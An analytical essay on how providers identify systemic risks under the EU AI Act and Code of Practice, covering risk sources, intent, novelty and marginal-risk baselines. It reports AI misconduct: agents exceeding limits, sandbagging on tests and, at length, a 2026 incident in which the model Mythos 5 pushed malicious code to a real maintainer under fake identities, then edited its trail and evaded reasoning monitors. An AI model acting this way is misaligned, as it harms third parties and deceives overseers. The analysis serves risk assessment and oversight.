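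Providers can change a model's tendencies through training, and so can companies that adapt the model for their own products. A bank might make a model more cautious about giving financial advice, while someone else might remove its reluctance to deceive. Test results for the original model may not apply to either version.

### Affordances and other circumstances

The circumstances are how people release, connect and use a model, and the world in which they use it. Examples are the model's access to tools, its number of users and the vulnerability of whatever it might affect. Another is the balance between attackers and defenders, which depends partly on how many malicious actors there are and what they want.

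An AI system that does well in one setting can do badly in another, as an Anthropic experiment involving small sums shows. Gardhouse and colleagues recount that the company had its model Claude run a small office vending machine, which lost money. A later version, with better models and oversight tools, did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system was then used at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

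To assess circumstances, a provider has to study deployment and users. Samwald and colleagues suggest market analysis, incident databases, interviews, privacy-preserving logs, and monitoring of known malware and public forums. This evidence is patchy because a provider can observe activity on its own service but may know little about what its business customers do and almost nothing about downloaded copies. The first users may also be more skilled or more careful than later ones.

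Different parties control a model's circumstances. The provider decides how to release the model, the company building a product chooses the tools, and the organisation using the product decides how closely staff supervise it. These circumstances can change quickly, since a customer can connect a model to a payment system in an afternoon. The Code requires lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points that the provider chooses, which can include wider user access or new affordances. If the provider sets triggers only by training compute, connecting the model to a payment system would not prompt one of these tests.

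### One risk with three sources

An attack on hospitals might depend on a capable model, weak safeguards and exposed computer networks. Suppose criminals attempt 2,000 intrusions into European hospitals in a year. In half of the attempts, they get past the model's safeguards and use its help. In the rest, they fall back on older tools. One hospital in five has a weakness that outsiders can reach. Attacks on those hospitals succeed 30 per cent of the time with the model and 5 per cent with older tools.

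These invented figures give 60 successful attacks with the model's help and 10 without it. Had the model not existed, there would have been 20, so it adds 50. Changing one source at a time gives these results:

| Situation | Successful attacks | Added by the model |
|---|---|---|
| All three sources present | 70 | 50 |
| The model is no better than older tools | 20 | 0 |
| Safeguards fail in 2% of attempts, not 50% | 22 | 2 |
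| One hospital in 25 is exposed, not one in five | 14 | 10 |

Securing the hospitals prevents the most attacks, but the provider can't do that. It can improve its safeguards, which removes nearly all of the risk the model adds. The calculation is too simple because it treats the sources as independent. A more capable model might find weaknesses in hospitals that had seemed secure, and cheaper attacks might lead to more attempts. Multiplying separate estimates could then understate the risk.

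Cyber offence stays on a signatory's list whatever these figures are. For other risks, a provider should identify them without giving itself credit for its own safeguards, even if those are strong. The vulnerability of safeguards is one of the listed sources, but the Code's procedure deals with safeguards mainly after identification, when the provider decides whether a risk is acceptable. The Model Report must also compare each systemic risk when safeguards are in place with the same risk when the model's abilities are fully drawn out. A provider that left a risk off its list because of its safeguards would never have to make that comparison.

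### Sources specific to AI agents

An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal through a series of actions, using tools with limited human supervision. A model's autonomy and access to tools can help bring it into scope, and they are also relevant when the provider identifies risks. In its FAQ on agents, the European Commission points to several relevant sources of risk in the Code: autonomous operation, long-horizon planning, access to tools, the level of human oversight and interaction with other AI systems. The Commission describes its regulatory thinking on agents as preliminary.

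Some risks arise only once a company has placed a model in a specific agent, with its own tools and environment. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that model providers can't fully anticipate these risks, so companies have to keep refining their risk management during deployment. The number of possible set-ups supports this argument. A company choosing three tools from 20 has 1,140 possible combinations, before counting different instructions, permissions and users.

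The Code still requires the provider to consider, as far as reasonably foreseeable, the software into which others may integrate its model. An agent with access to email and a company's files is easy to foresee, but one customer's unusual combination of accounting programs may not be.

A further difficulty is that knowledge is divided. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that model providers usually have more technical expertise, while the companies that build and use agents know more about the setting in which the agents are used. Some protections, such as preventing the reproduction of sensitive training data, work best in the model itself. Others, such as requiring a person to approve each payment, belong in the product.

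Groups of agents are even harder to assess, because the agents may belong to different companies. The Code lists collusion, poor coordination and conflict between AI systems as propensities, but testing a single model can't reveal them. Prandi and colleagues found no questions about any of them in the six benchmarks. A provider needs tests with several agents, and it has to guess which other companies' agents its own will interact with.

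### What the research literature counts as a source

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), the broadest review of the subject, lists more sources of risk than the Code, including some less closely tied to the model. The team searched three academic databases and found 1,781 documents, or 1,452 after removing duplicates. Three researchers independently screened these by title and abstract. The team then checked 112 of these more thoroughly and included 86, from which it drew 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources.

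Some of the review's 50 sources closely match entries in the Code, such as an ability to persuade or limited human oversight. Others concern people, markets and governments, including competitive races between developers, people's tendency to trust automated advice too much, dependence on a few suppliers, and the difficulty of recognising harm that builds up slowly. The Code doesn't list competitive races, although pressure to release a model quickly could weaken every safeguard the provider has. Since the list isn't exhaustive, a provider can add this source, but it may be reluctant to name its own commercial incentives as a risk.

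Uuk and colleagues conclude that systemic risks rarely have a single source and are usually cumulative, more like climate change than a sudden accident. Capability tests alone are therefore poorly suited to assessing them. However, Uuk and colleagues recorded what academics have written about and didn't judge whether any source was plausible or important. This first version relied on a rapid reading of the 86 documents, many of which had not been peer reviewed. The total of fifty sources is also rather arbitrary, because the entries overlap. For example, "indifference to human values" and objectives "misaligned with human intentions" are listed separately.

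The line between risks and sources is also sometimes unclear. The taxonomy lists governance failure as a category of risk, but regulation falling behind technology as a source. Either choice is defensible, but a provider should not record the same problem as both a risk and a source and then count the second entry as extra evidence.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) instead sorts risks by how the harm arises, into misuse, malfunctions and "systemic risks" from widespread deployment across society and the economy. A criminal's cyberattack is misuse in that report but can be a systemic risk under the AI Act. A provider that started only from the report's "systemic" chapter would therefore miss some risks that the Code requires it to assess.

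### Large-scale discrimination and the capability requirement

Article 3(65) requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, yet 23 of the Code's 37 sources of systemic risk are not capabilities. These rules are compatible because a source only has to contribute to a risk. Recital 110 also describes systemic risks as influenced by a model's reliability, fairness and security, its access to tools and the way its provider releases it. In the case of loss of control, a tendency to resist being shut down does little damage in a weak model, but it could be very dangerous in one that can plan and act by itself. The tendency is a source of the risk, which is still specific to high-impact capabilities because the serious danger arises only in models that have them.

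Discrimination is a harder case, because a biased model can do harm without being advanced. The second draft, from December 2024, still required signatories to treat large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, and described it as coming "from model propensities". Its examples were high-stakes automated decisions about large numbers of people, and models that pass illegal patterns on to many products. The draft explicitly excluded intentional misuse.

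That month CDT (2024) asked the drafters to expand the category. It cited evidence of serious and possibly intractable bias in current models, and the likelihood that organisations would use them in many kinds of decisions. The drafters instead removed discrimination from the main list in March 2025, citing their focus on high-impact capabilities and the protection that other laws offer. However, the third draft and the final Code both kept discriminatory bias as a source of risk.

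CDT disputed both of the drafters' reasons. On capabilities, it cited research finding that making models larger could increase their prejudice against African-American English even as they got better at processing it. This contradicts the assumption that bias always shrinks as models improve. But the research concerns one American dialect and can't show how today's best models treat job applicants in Europe.

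CDT's objection to relying on other laws is stronger. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems apply to products, and a product built on a biased model may fall outside them. Even where they apply, the product's maker must address only risks it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, and it usually can't redesign someone else's model. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest technology companies as gatekeepers, requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

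The joint letter that CDT published the same month added that outside evaluators would examine only the risks the provider had identified, and that the provider could refuse to tell companies building on its model about other risks.

Developments in 2026 have both narrowed and widened the gap. Gardhouse and colleagues report that the Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk unless its provider clearly excludes high-risk uses in all relevant materials. The amended Act also requires a system's original provider to share documentation, known limitations and testing access with a company that turns the system into a high-risk one, unless the provider has clearly ruled out such a change. But the main high-risk duties, which account for much of the protection the drafters were counting on, now start in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.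 Data protection and anti-discrimination law apply in the meantime.

A gap in other laws can't make a risk systemic under Article 3(65), so the provider still has to ask whether advanced capabilities make the risk worse. Suppose an older recruitment model screens 100,000 applicants from a minority group each year and wrongly rejects an extra 3 per cent of them, harming 3,000 people. A newer model cuts the error to 1 per cent, but employers use it on 2 million such applicants, so it harms 20,000.

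If employers switched because the new model can conduct interviews and judge a whole career history, its capabilities have increased the harm, and the risk meets the specificity condition when the provider compares levels of risk. If they switched because the model was cheap, an older model at the same price might have done as much damage, and the risk probably doesn't meet the condition. A bias benchmark can't distinguish these cases, so the provider would need to ask employers why they handed over the decisions.

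## Intent: misuse, accidents and misaligned models

A biased recruitment tool can harm thousands of people without anyone intending it, while someone normally does intend the harm from a cyberattack. The Code's first draft recorded this difference under the heading "intent", which the drafters later dropped. A provider still has to decide how much weight to give the difference, which requires knowing whose intent is meant.

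### Whose intent?

When people call an AI risk intentional, they usually mean that the user intends harm. Someone who asks a model for help breaking into a bank intends harm, unlike a student who asks the same model how banks protect themselves. The provider's intent is much less informative, because providers almost never want their models to cause harm. By that standard, nearly every AI risk, including terrorism, would be unintentional.

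It also makes sense to speak of something like intent in a model. An AI agent can pursue a goal over hundreds of steps, choose between plans and hide its activity from people who might stop it. Calling this intent means only that the harmful step was part of the plan the model was following, rather than a mistake in carrying it out. It doesn't imply that the model is conscious or has wishes.

These kinds of intent can differ within a single event. Suppose an office worker asks an agent to finish a report, and the agent breaks into a colleague's account to get the missing figures. The worker meant no harm, and the provider had trained the model not to do such things, but the break-in was part of the agent's plan. Whether the break-in was intentional therefore depends on whose intent is being considered.

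### Four routes to the same blackout

Suppose that an advanced model contributes to a power cut that leaves three million people without electricity for two days. This could happen in at least four ways:

- Misuse: criminals use the model to break into the grid operator's control system and shut it down.
- Accident: the operator uses the model to forecast demand, the model gets a cold day badly wrong, and the grid fails.
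- Misalignment: the operator tells an agent to cut costs, and the agent switches off reserve capacity that it had instructions to keep.
- Harm from many separate decisions: forty electricity traders follow the same model's advice at the same moment, and their combined trades leave the grid short of power.

The line between accident and misalignment is the hardest to draw. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) describes alignment as whether a model "reliably acts as intended", which includes respecting the limits people have given it. The forecasting model was trying to do what the operator wanted but failed, whereas the cost-cutting agent could have followed its instructions but did something else. In practice, an agent that does something else may have misunderstood, and one way to check is to supply the missing information and see whether its behaviour changes.

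Harm that results from many separate decisions has no culprit. Hacker and colleagues give the example of financial institutions that use models trained on similar data, behave like a herd and make markets more volatile in a crisis. The first draft allowed for such cases by including "none" among the possible actors driving a risk.

Real events can also combine these routes. Someone might deliberately remove a model's safeguards and then lose control of it, causing damage they did not intend. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* allowed for this by listing unintended tendencies, technical failures, intentional modifications and attempts to bypass safeguards as possible origins of a loss of control.

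### Why the first draft called misalignment unintentional

The entry in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reads "unintentional (including misalignment)". The drafters gave no reason for it, but Recital 110 of the Act suggests one. The recital, which appears in full on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, contrasts "intentional misuse" with "unintended issues of control", which it links to a model's alignment with human intent. Intent in the recital therefore means human intent, so misalignment is unintentional by definition, because a misaligned model does something people didn't intend.

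The draft also had a separate entry for the actor, with "autonomous AI agent" as one option. An assessor could therefore record that an AI agent drove the harm and that no human wanted it, without deciding whether a machine can intend anything.

That was a sensible way to avoid a philosophical dispute, but it put a bad forecast and an agent that deceives its operators under the same label. The two need different remedies, because greater capability will probably reduce forecasting errors but can make a deceptive agent more dangerous. The label also fails if a saboteur has tampered with the training data to make the model misbehave later, because the model then departs from its provider's intent but does what the saboteur planned.

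### Where intent remains in the law and the Code

Article 3(65) doesn't mention intent. It covers foreseeable harm, and a provider can foresee an accident as well as an attack. Recital 110 lists "conditions of misuse" among the things that influence systemic risks. On this wording, misuse can make a risk larger or smaller, but a risk can be systemic without a malicious user.

In the final Code, Samwald and colleagues list inappropriate use as a source of risk alongside the motivation of malicious actors. One example of inappropriate use is giving a model work beyond its abilities, so the list also covers people who are careless but not malicious.

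The role of intent differs across the four specified systemic risks. The weapons category covers "attacks or accidents", so it includes both a terrorist attack and a legitimate laboratory's accidental release of a pathogen after following a model's faulty advice. The description of cyber offence mentions only attacks and "malicious actors". Loss of control can occur without a human wrongdoer.

The wording on harmful manipulation changed after the third draft, which told providers to consider whether a model could enable manipulative techniques "irrespective of the intention" of the company supplying or using the AI system. The final Code omits that phrase and refers to the "strategic distortion" of behaviour or beliefs, which sounds deliberate. A companion chatbot tuned to keep people talking might shift the beliefs of millions without anyone intending it. A provider could now argue that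 this falls outside the specified risk of harmful manipulation, but it would still have to consider the chatbot's effects as a possible risk to society or to public mental health.

Intent has its clearest effect on testing. Samwald and colleagues require providers to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the misuse actors in the relevant scenario could. Providers must also test the model as it is expected to be used, with equivalent tools and software. For the blackout, the provider needs one set of tests run by people as skilled as the criminals and another that uses the forecasting software a grid operator would run. The provider can infer little about one set from good results in the other. The provider must also minimise the chance that the model deceives its testers, for instance by performing badly on purpose.

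The Code treats a model most like a hostile person in its security rules. Its definition of "insider threats" covers "hostile operations by humans, AI models, and/or AI systems" and accidental leaks. A model that tries to copy itself out of the company's servers therefore belongs in the same category as an employee who steals the model. The drafters didn't need to settle whether a model has intentions, because the company has to protect its servers either way.

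### The Digital Services Act names intentional manipulation

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is more explicit about intent. It requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess four kinds of systemic risk, which Hacker and colleagues summarise as the spread of illegal content, negative effects on fundamental rights, risks to civic debate and elections, and harm to minors and public well-being. Article 34(2) also requires these companies to analyse whether and how "intentional manipulation of their service" influences those risks, including through inauthentic use, such as networks of fake accounts, and automated exploitation.

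Article 34(2) of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to find out whether someone is deliberately making a risk worse. Article 55 of the AI Act has no such requirement. But even under the Digital Services Act, intent doesn't determine which risks a company must assess. A false rumour before an election poses a risk to the vote whether it spreads by itself or fake accounts push it, and the platform has to assess that risk in both cases. This is a good model for a provider of general-purpose AI, which can use intent to understand a risk without using it to exclude risks from assessment.

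### Equal harm, equal status

The argument against letting intent decide whether a risk is systemic runs as follows:

1. A risk is systemic if it meets the three conditions of Article 3(65): specificity, market impact and propagation.
2. The size of a risk depends on the probability and severity of the harm.
3. None of this refers to anyone's state of mind, so two risks can match in all these respects and differ only in intent.
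4. Risks that match on everything the definition asks about must have the same status.
5. Intent therefore can't decide by itself whether a risk is systemic.

In the blackout example, three million people lose power for two days whether criminals or a bad forecast caused the blackout. If both causes are equally probable, and both depend on capabilities that only the most advanced models have, a provider would have no good reason to assess one and ignore the other.

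The third premise is the easiest to dispute, because accidents and attacks are seldom alike in practice. Attackers can choose the coldest night of the year and strike several grids at once. But such an attack is a stronger candidate for the list because it is more severe, and an accident that did as much damage would be just as strong a candidate.

Accidents may also fail the specificity condition more often, since many of them happen because a model isn't good enough. A weaker model would make at least as many forecasting errors. But an accident can still meet the condition, for example if operators hand over control of the grid only because the newest model is so capable. Here too, whether the condition is met depends on the model's capability rather than anyone's intent.

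Article 55 is meant to make providers find and reduce risks before anyone is hurt, not to decide who is guilty. Most people think deliberate harm is worse than accidental harm, and criminal law usually punishes it more severely, which is a good principle for deciding guilt. The Code also separates reducing risk from assigning guilt, since its signatories recognise that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing".

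### Attackers adapt to safeguards

A provider that ignored intent would get its risk estimates wrong. Suppose a model's safeguards fail on one harmful request in 1,000. A user who makes one such request has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting dangerous help. An attacker who tries 2,000 different wordings has about an 86 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent. The attacker can then publish the wording that worked. Until the provider notices, the safeguard will fail almost every time for anyone who copies it.

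Past failure rates are more useful for predicting accidents than attacks. If a forecasting tool makes a serious error once in 1,000 days, that figure is a reasonable guide to the future as long as people keep using the tool in the same way. Once engineers correct the error, it usually stays corrected. But an attacker who finds one route closed looks for another, and the old figures cover only the old route. A record of no attacks is also weak evidence about future attacks, because earlier models may not have been worth using for one.

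The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". When providers test their safeguards, they must also consider how likely the safeguards' effectiveness is to change. For model theft, the Code describes a typical opponent, equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. It has no such description for people who misuse a model, so each provider has to decide how skilled and persistent an attacker to plan for.

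Motive can also lower an estimate of risk, since few people want to cause a catastrophe and most of those people lack the skill. But small proportions matter when a model has many users. If one user in 10 million would misuse a model this way, a model with 500 million users would have 50 such users.

Misaligned models fall between misuse and accidents. There may be no human attacker looking for weaknesses, but risk estimates from tests can still be too low if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

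The two arguments are compatible because intent is evidence about the size of a risk, which helps determine whether the risk is systemic. For the blackout, a provider should use hostile testers to estimate the chance of an attack and records of ordinary use to estimate the chance of an accident. It should then judge both estimates by the same standard and combine them. If each of the four routes independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a blackout in a given year, the chance of at least one blackout is nearly 4 per cent. A provider that split the risk by intent and dismissed each part as too small would overlook most of it.

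### How the MIT AI Risk Repository codes intent

The AI Risk Repository, which Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere launched in 2024, collects risks from published frameworks. It codes each risk by entity (whether a human or an AI system causes it), intent (whether the harm is an expected or unexpected result of pursuing a goal) and timing (whether it occurs before or after deployment). Each code also has an "other" option for when the published framework is unclear.

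The 2024 version of the AI Risk Repository contained 777 risks from 43 frameworks. It attributed 51 per cent of them to AI systems and 34 per cent to humans. It coded 35 per cent as intentional and 37 per cent as unintentional, and placed 65 per cent after deployment and 10 per cent before. The team has since added many more frameworks, so the current shares may differ. The figures count descriptions in the literature and don't measure how likely or serious the harms are. They suggest that a provider that looked only for malicious users, or only for malfunctions, would start with a very incomplete list.

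The repository codes entity and intent separately, so it can classify harm as intentionally caused by an AI system. A case in which an agent lies to get a task done would count as intentional there but unintentional in the Code's first draft, because intent is based on the agent's goal in the repository and on what humans wanted in the draft.

### A test that reached real people

An incident in July 2026 shows the difficulty. AISI was testing models on a hacking exercise in which an agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, it had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs with seven models. AISI counted 19 unauthorised actions by agents against real people or organisations, spread across ten of the runs.

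Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's model Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), they occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. The other two came from one run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

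AISI had neither asked for this nor explicitly forbidden it. In some runs, a faulty task description made the exercise look impossible by the intended route, which may have encouraged the agent to look for another. But the agent did the same in other runs, where it had all the instructions it needed.

The conduct was unintentional if judged by what AISI and Anthropic wanted, but intentional if judged by the agent's plan, since the deception served the task. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless, which is hard to call an accident.

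The model may have made an honest mistake, since it had written in its reasoning that the people it was targeting were simulated characters in the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested this explanation by giving the model better information. During a long task, a model works from a summary of its progress. The researchers added up to 16 statements to that summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, then let the model continue in a simulation without internet access. Separately, they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

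It took an average of about four additions before Mythos 5 answered, more often than not, that an attack would be harmful and outside the limits of the exercise. It still carried out the attack in every sample the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

These results make an honest mistake a poor explanation for the behaviour. They are limited because the new information arrived mid-task, in a summary that also contained conflicting statements, whereas such information normally appears in the instructions. A simulated replay also can't establish what the model took to be real in July. But if missing information had been the whole problem, supplying it should have changed the behaviour much more than it did.

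The model's written reasoning is further evidence of this. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. Honest mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion, and the researchers found none that did. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning".

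Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued an attack in situations where they said, when asked, that it would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, just three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions. The share of attack runs that included any explicit reasoning about harm ranged from 11 to 57 per cent across models.

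*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged its model's behaviour severe. In an assessment of other cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic had already described "recklessness", meaning a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task. In law, a reckless person knowingly takes an unjustified risk without necessarily wanting the harm. That definition describes the July conduct better than either of the first draft's labels. It fits best where the model's reasoning mentioned the danger, while carelessness may be the closer comparison where it did not.

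The choice of label makes little difference to a provider deciding whether such a risk is systemic. The Code always treats loss of control as systemic, and its definition includes losing the ability to "reliably direct" a model. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, so the agents could still be shut down, but it had not reliably directed them. The Code also always treats cyber offence as systemic, although its wording about "enabling" attacks fits a human attacker better.

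The absence of a malicious user matters more for the choice of safeguards. Vetting customers would not have prevented the incident, because AISI was a trusted tester. Tighter limits on internet access could have prevented it, and AISI is now introducing them, along with monitoring during each test. A monitor that searches a model's reasoning for bad intentions may be unreliable. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning contained a justification for it.

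Estimating how often this would happen in ordinary use is harder. Nine runs out of 43 is about 21 per cent, but AISI's tests combined a difficult task with open internet access and disabled filters. The runs also weren't independent, since one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents used. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings. To get a usable figure, a provider would have to run separate trials under normal conditions and count what the agents did, whatever reasons they gave.

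## Novelty: new harms, new capabilities and unfamiliar evidence

The incident in AISI's July tests was partly familiar. People had already used invented identities to get malicious code into open-source software, most famously in 2024, when someone planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. But an AI agent could now run such a campaign by itself, and there was little evidence of how often agents would do so in ordinary use.

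The Code's first draft had one pair of labels for all this, "precedented" and "unprecedented". But a risk can be novel in at least three ways:

- New harm: nothing of the kind has happened before.
- New feasibility: the harm is familiar, but a new capability lets more people cause it or makes it worse.
- Thin evidence: there is little data on how likely or severe the harm is.

A risk can be novel in one of these ways without being novel in the others:

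| Risk | New harm? | New feasibility through frontier capabilities? | Thin evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans permanently lose control of an AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An amateur causes an epidemic with an advanced model's help | No | Yes | Yes |
| Criminals send fraud emails that an older model writes equally well | No | No | No |
| People become dependent on chatbots that imitate dead relatives | Arguably | No, simple models can do this | Yes |

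Only new feasibility bears directly on whether a risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. The risk of an epidemic can therefore meet that condition, even though epidemics are ancient. Dependence on an imitation of a dead parent may be a new harm, but if a modest model from several years ago can produce a convincing imitation, the risk probably doesn't meet it. As with the recruitment models, a lower price alone isn't enough to meet the condition.

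Thin evidence affects how confident a provider can be about probability and severity. Carey goes further and argues that the Act uses "systemic risk" as a stand-in for uncertainty about what general-purpose models will do. Carey quotes the sociologist Charles Perrow, who wrote of nuclear power that people had not given the technology "enough time to express" itself. This plausibly explains why the EU legislated, but uncertainty isn't a condition of Article 3(65), so a provider can't classify a risk as systemic just because nobody has studied it.

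Carey also distinguishes uncertainty from ambiguity, where people interpret the same findings differently. More data would show how many users of companion chatbots stop seeing their friends, but people could still disagree about whether that harms "society as a whole".

### Marginal risk depends on the baseline

To find out whether a model makes a harm newly feasible, a provider has to estimate the model's marginal risk against a baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the AI governance research centre GovAI, says this comparison is often appropriate because it shows how much a model increases risk. Some companies track only "net new" risks for similar reasons. It is difficult to decide what the baseline, a world without the model, looks like.

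*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes two baselines for measuring marginal risk. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI, for example by assuming the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. According to GovAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon indicate that they consider risk relative to their competitors' models, which is a post-AI comparison.

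A post-AI baseline can rise with every release. Suppose that a certain kind of disaster has a 1.0 per cent chance of happening each year, and that five successive models each add 0.3 percentage points. A rule forbids any model that adds more than 0.5 points. The numbers are purely illustrative:

| Model released | Added to the previous level | Yearly probability | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
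| None | – | 1.0% | – |
| First | 0.3 points | 1.3% | 0.3 points |
| Second | 0.3 points | 1.6% | 0.6 points |
| Third | 0.3 points | 1.9% | 0.9 points |
| Fourth | 0.3 points | 2.2% | 1.2 points |
| Fifth | 0.3 points | 2.5% | 1.5 points |

All five models pass, yet the yearly probability of a disaster has risen from 1.0 to 2.5 per cent. Over ten years, that increase raises the chance of at least one disaster from about 10 per cent to about 22 per cent. The five models could come from five companies that all obeyed the rule. If the companies had measured from the original 1.0 per cent, the second model would already have exceeded the limit.

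A proportional limit would allow faster growth. If each model may increase the existing risk by 30 per cent, five models can raise the probability from 1.0 to 3.7 per cent, and each further model would add more than the last. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could easily produce such exponential growth.

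*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that frontier AI lacks the stable baseline against which most mature safety-critical industries judge their systems. Standards can also slip suddenly. GovAI describes how one company might weaken its safeguards and lead many others to do the same, each believing that this adds no risk. They may sometimes be right about misuse, since a determined criminal can switch to the laxer company's model. But accidents happen to a model's own users, so if a company weakens its protections against bad health advice, more of its users may be hurt, even if its competitors' models are just as bad.

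A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. As AI spreads, a world with only 2023 technology becomes harder to imagine and impossible to observe. Defenders also use newer models, so a provider would have to guess how both attackers and defenders would have managed without them. A fixed baseline can also make the latest model look responsible for risk that earlier models added. In the example, cancelling the fifth model would leave the probability at 2.2 per cent, not 1.0. A provider deciding what a release would change needs the increase of 0.3 percentage points, while a regulator deciding whether the total risk is tolerable needs the 2.5 per cent figure. Reporting both would prevent most of the confusion.

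Whether other models belong in the baseline also depends on whether they will remain available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that a company can quickly withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one that people have downloaded. A provider releasing a downloadable model therefore shouldn't assume that a competitor's online service will stay available, because the competitor might shut it down and leave the downloadable model as the main source of help.

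Under the Act, a capability counts as high-impact even if it only matches those of the most advanced models. So when identifying systemic risks, a provider can't argue that its model adds no marginal risk because a competitor's model is equally capable. Otherwise, two companies that released equally capable models in the same week could each point to the other's model, and neither would have a systemic risk to assess. The provider should compare frontier models as a group with less advanced ones.

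### The rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The Code lets a provider do less work on a model that closely resembles one already judged safe. Samwald and colleagues call the older model a "safe reference model". It must either have been on the market before the Code was published or have completed the full assessment, with its risks found acceptable and its Model Report sent to the AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well enough and have no other reasonable grounds to believe that its risks are unacceptable.

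The new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular systemic risk if it meets three conditions:

- The provider doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way for the harm to happen.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error.
- There are no known differences, and no other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in risk.

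The provider may then skip outside evaluation for that risk and no longer has to give independent researchers free access to the model to study the risk. If the new model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can also skip the routine six-monthly update of its Model Report. It still has to identify the model's systemic risks, because the comparison comes after that step.

This gives some protection against a rising baseline. A provider can't normally use a competitor's closed model as a reference, because the provider needs access to everything a full assessment requires, including the model's parameters (the numerical values learned in training). The provider must also leave a wide enough safety margin where information is missing or measurements might be wrong. If a reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped.

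Small increases could still accumulate. The Code allows a provider to disregard "minor increases in capabilities" that cause no material increase in risk, but it doesn't define "material". In the illustrative example, going from 1.0 to 1.3 per cent is a 30 per cent rise, which should count as material. Ten successive rises of 3 per cent might each look negligible but together amount to about 34 per cent.

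The rule does not expressly stop a provider from using each new model as the reference for the next, provided that each one completes the required assessment. A provider could avoid this problem by comparing every new model with the first reference model as well as the latest. Even the first reference model may be a weak starting point, since a model on the market before July 2025 can qualify without having gone through the Code's full assessment.

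The Code's risk tiers offer better protection, because a model reaches a tier once it has that tier's defining ability, however little it improves on its predecessor. But each provider judges only the risks from its own model. The AI Office is better placed to notice total risk rising across models, since every Model Report must explain how the model materially changes the wider landscape of systemic risk.

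### When a frontier capability becomes ordinary

In July 2025 the drafting chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models on the EU market, in a statement published by the Future of Life Institute. Newer models have since overtaken all three, so a capability that counted as high-impact then may be ordinary now.

A risk can grow even as it stops being specific to the most advanced models. Suppose 1,000 people a year try to get an AI model's help with a dangerous laboratory procedure. At first, only one closed model is capable enough, and its safeguards stop 99 per cent of them, so 10 people get help. A year later, a downloadable model with easily removed safeguards is also capable enough, and 400 of the 1,000 people manage to run it. Forty times as many people now get help, but if the latest frontier models are no better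 at this procedure, the risk may no longer be specific to the most advanced models.

There are good reasons to remove such a risk from the list. The definition requires specificity, and withholding a new model doesn't stop people from using someone else's downloadable one. The company's safety staff might do more good by studying dangers that only its own model creates. Governments can respond to widely available capabilities in other ways, such as requiring laboratories to screen orders for dangerous genetic material. The Code's rules on theft follow similar logic. They exempt a model if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one downloadable model, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. This exemption could still leave a model worth stealing unprotected if the model is weaker in general but better at one dangerous task.

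The first reason to keep the risk on the list is that the people it could harm are in more danger than before. Removing it would also create an incentive problem, because every frontier provider could drop the risk as soon as one company released the capability to everyone. The provider of the downloadable model might not have to assess the risk either. If its model is large enough to fall within the scope of the rules but lags behind the frontier, the provider could argue that none of the model's risks are specific to high-impact capabilities.

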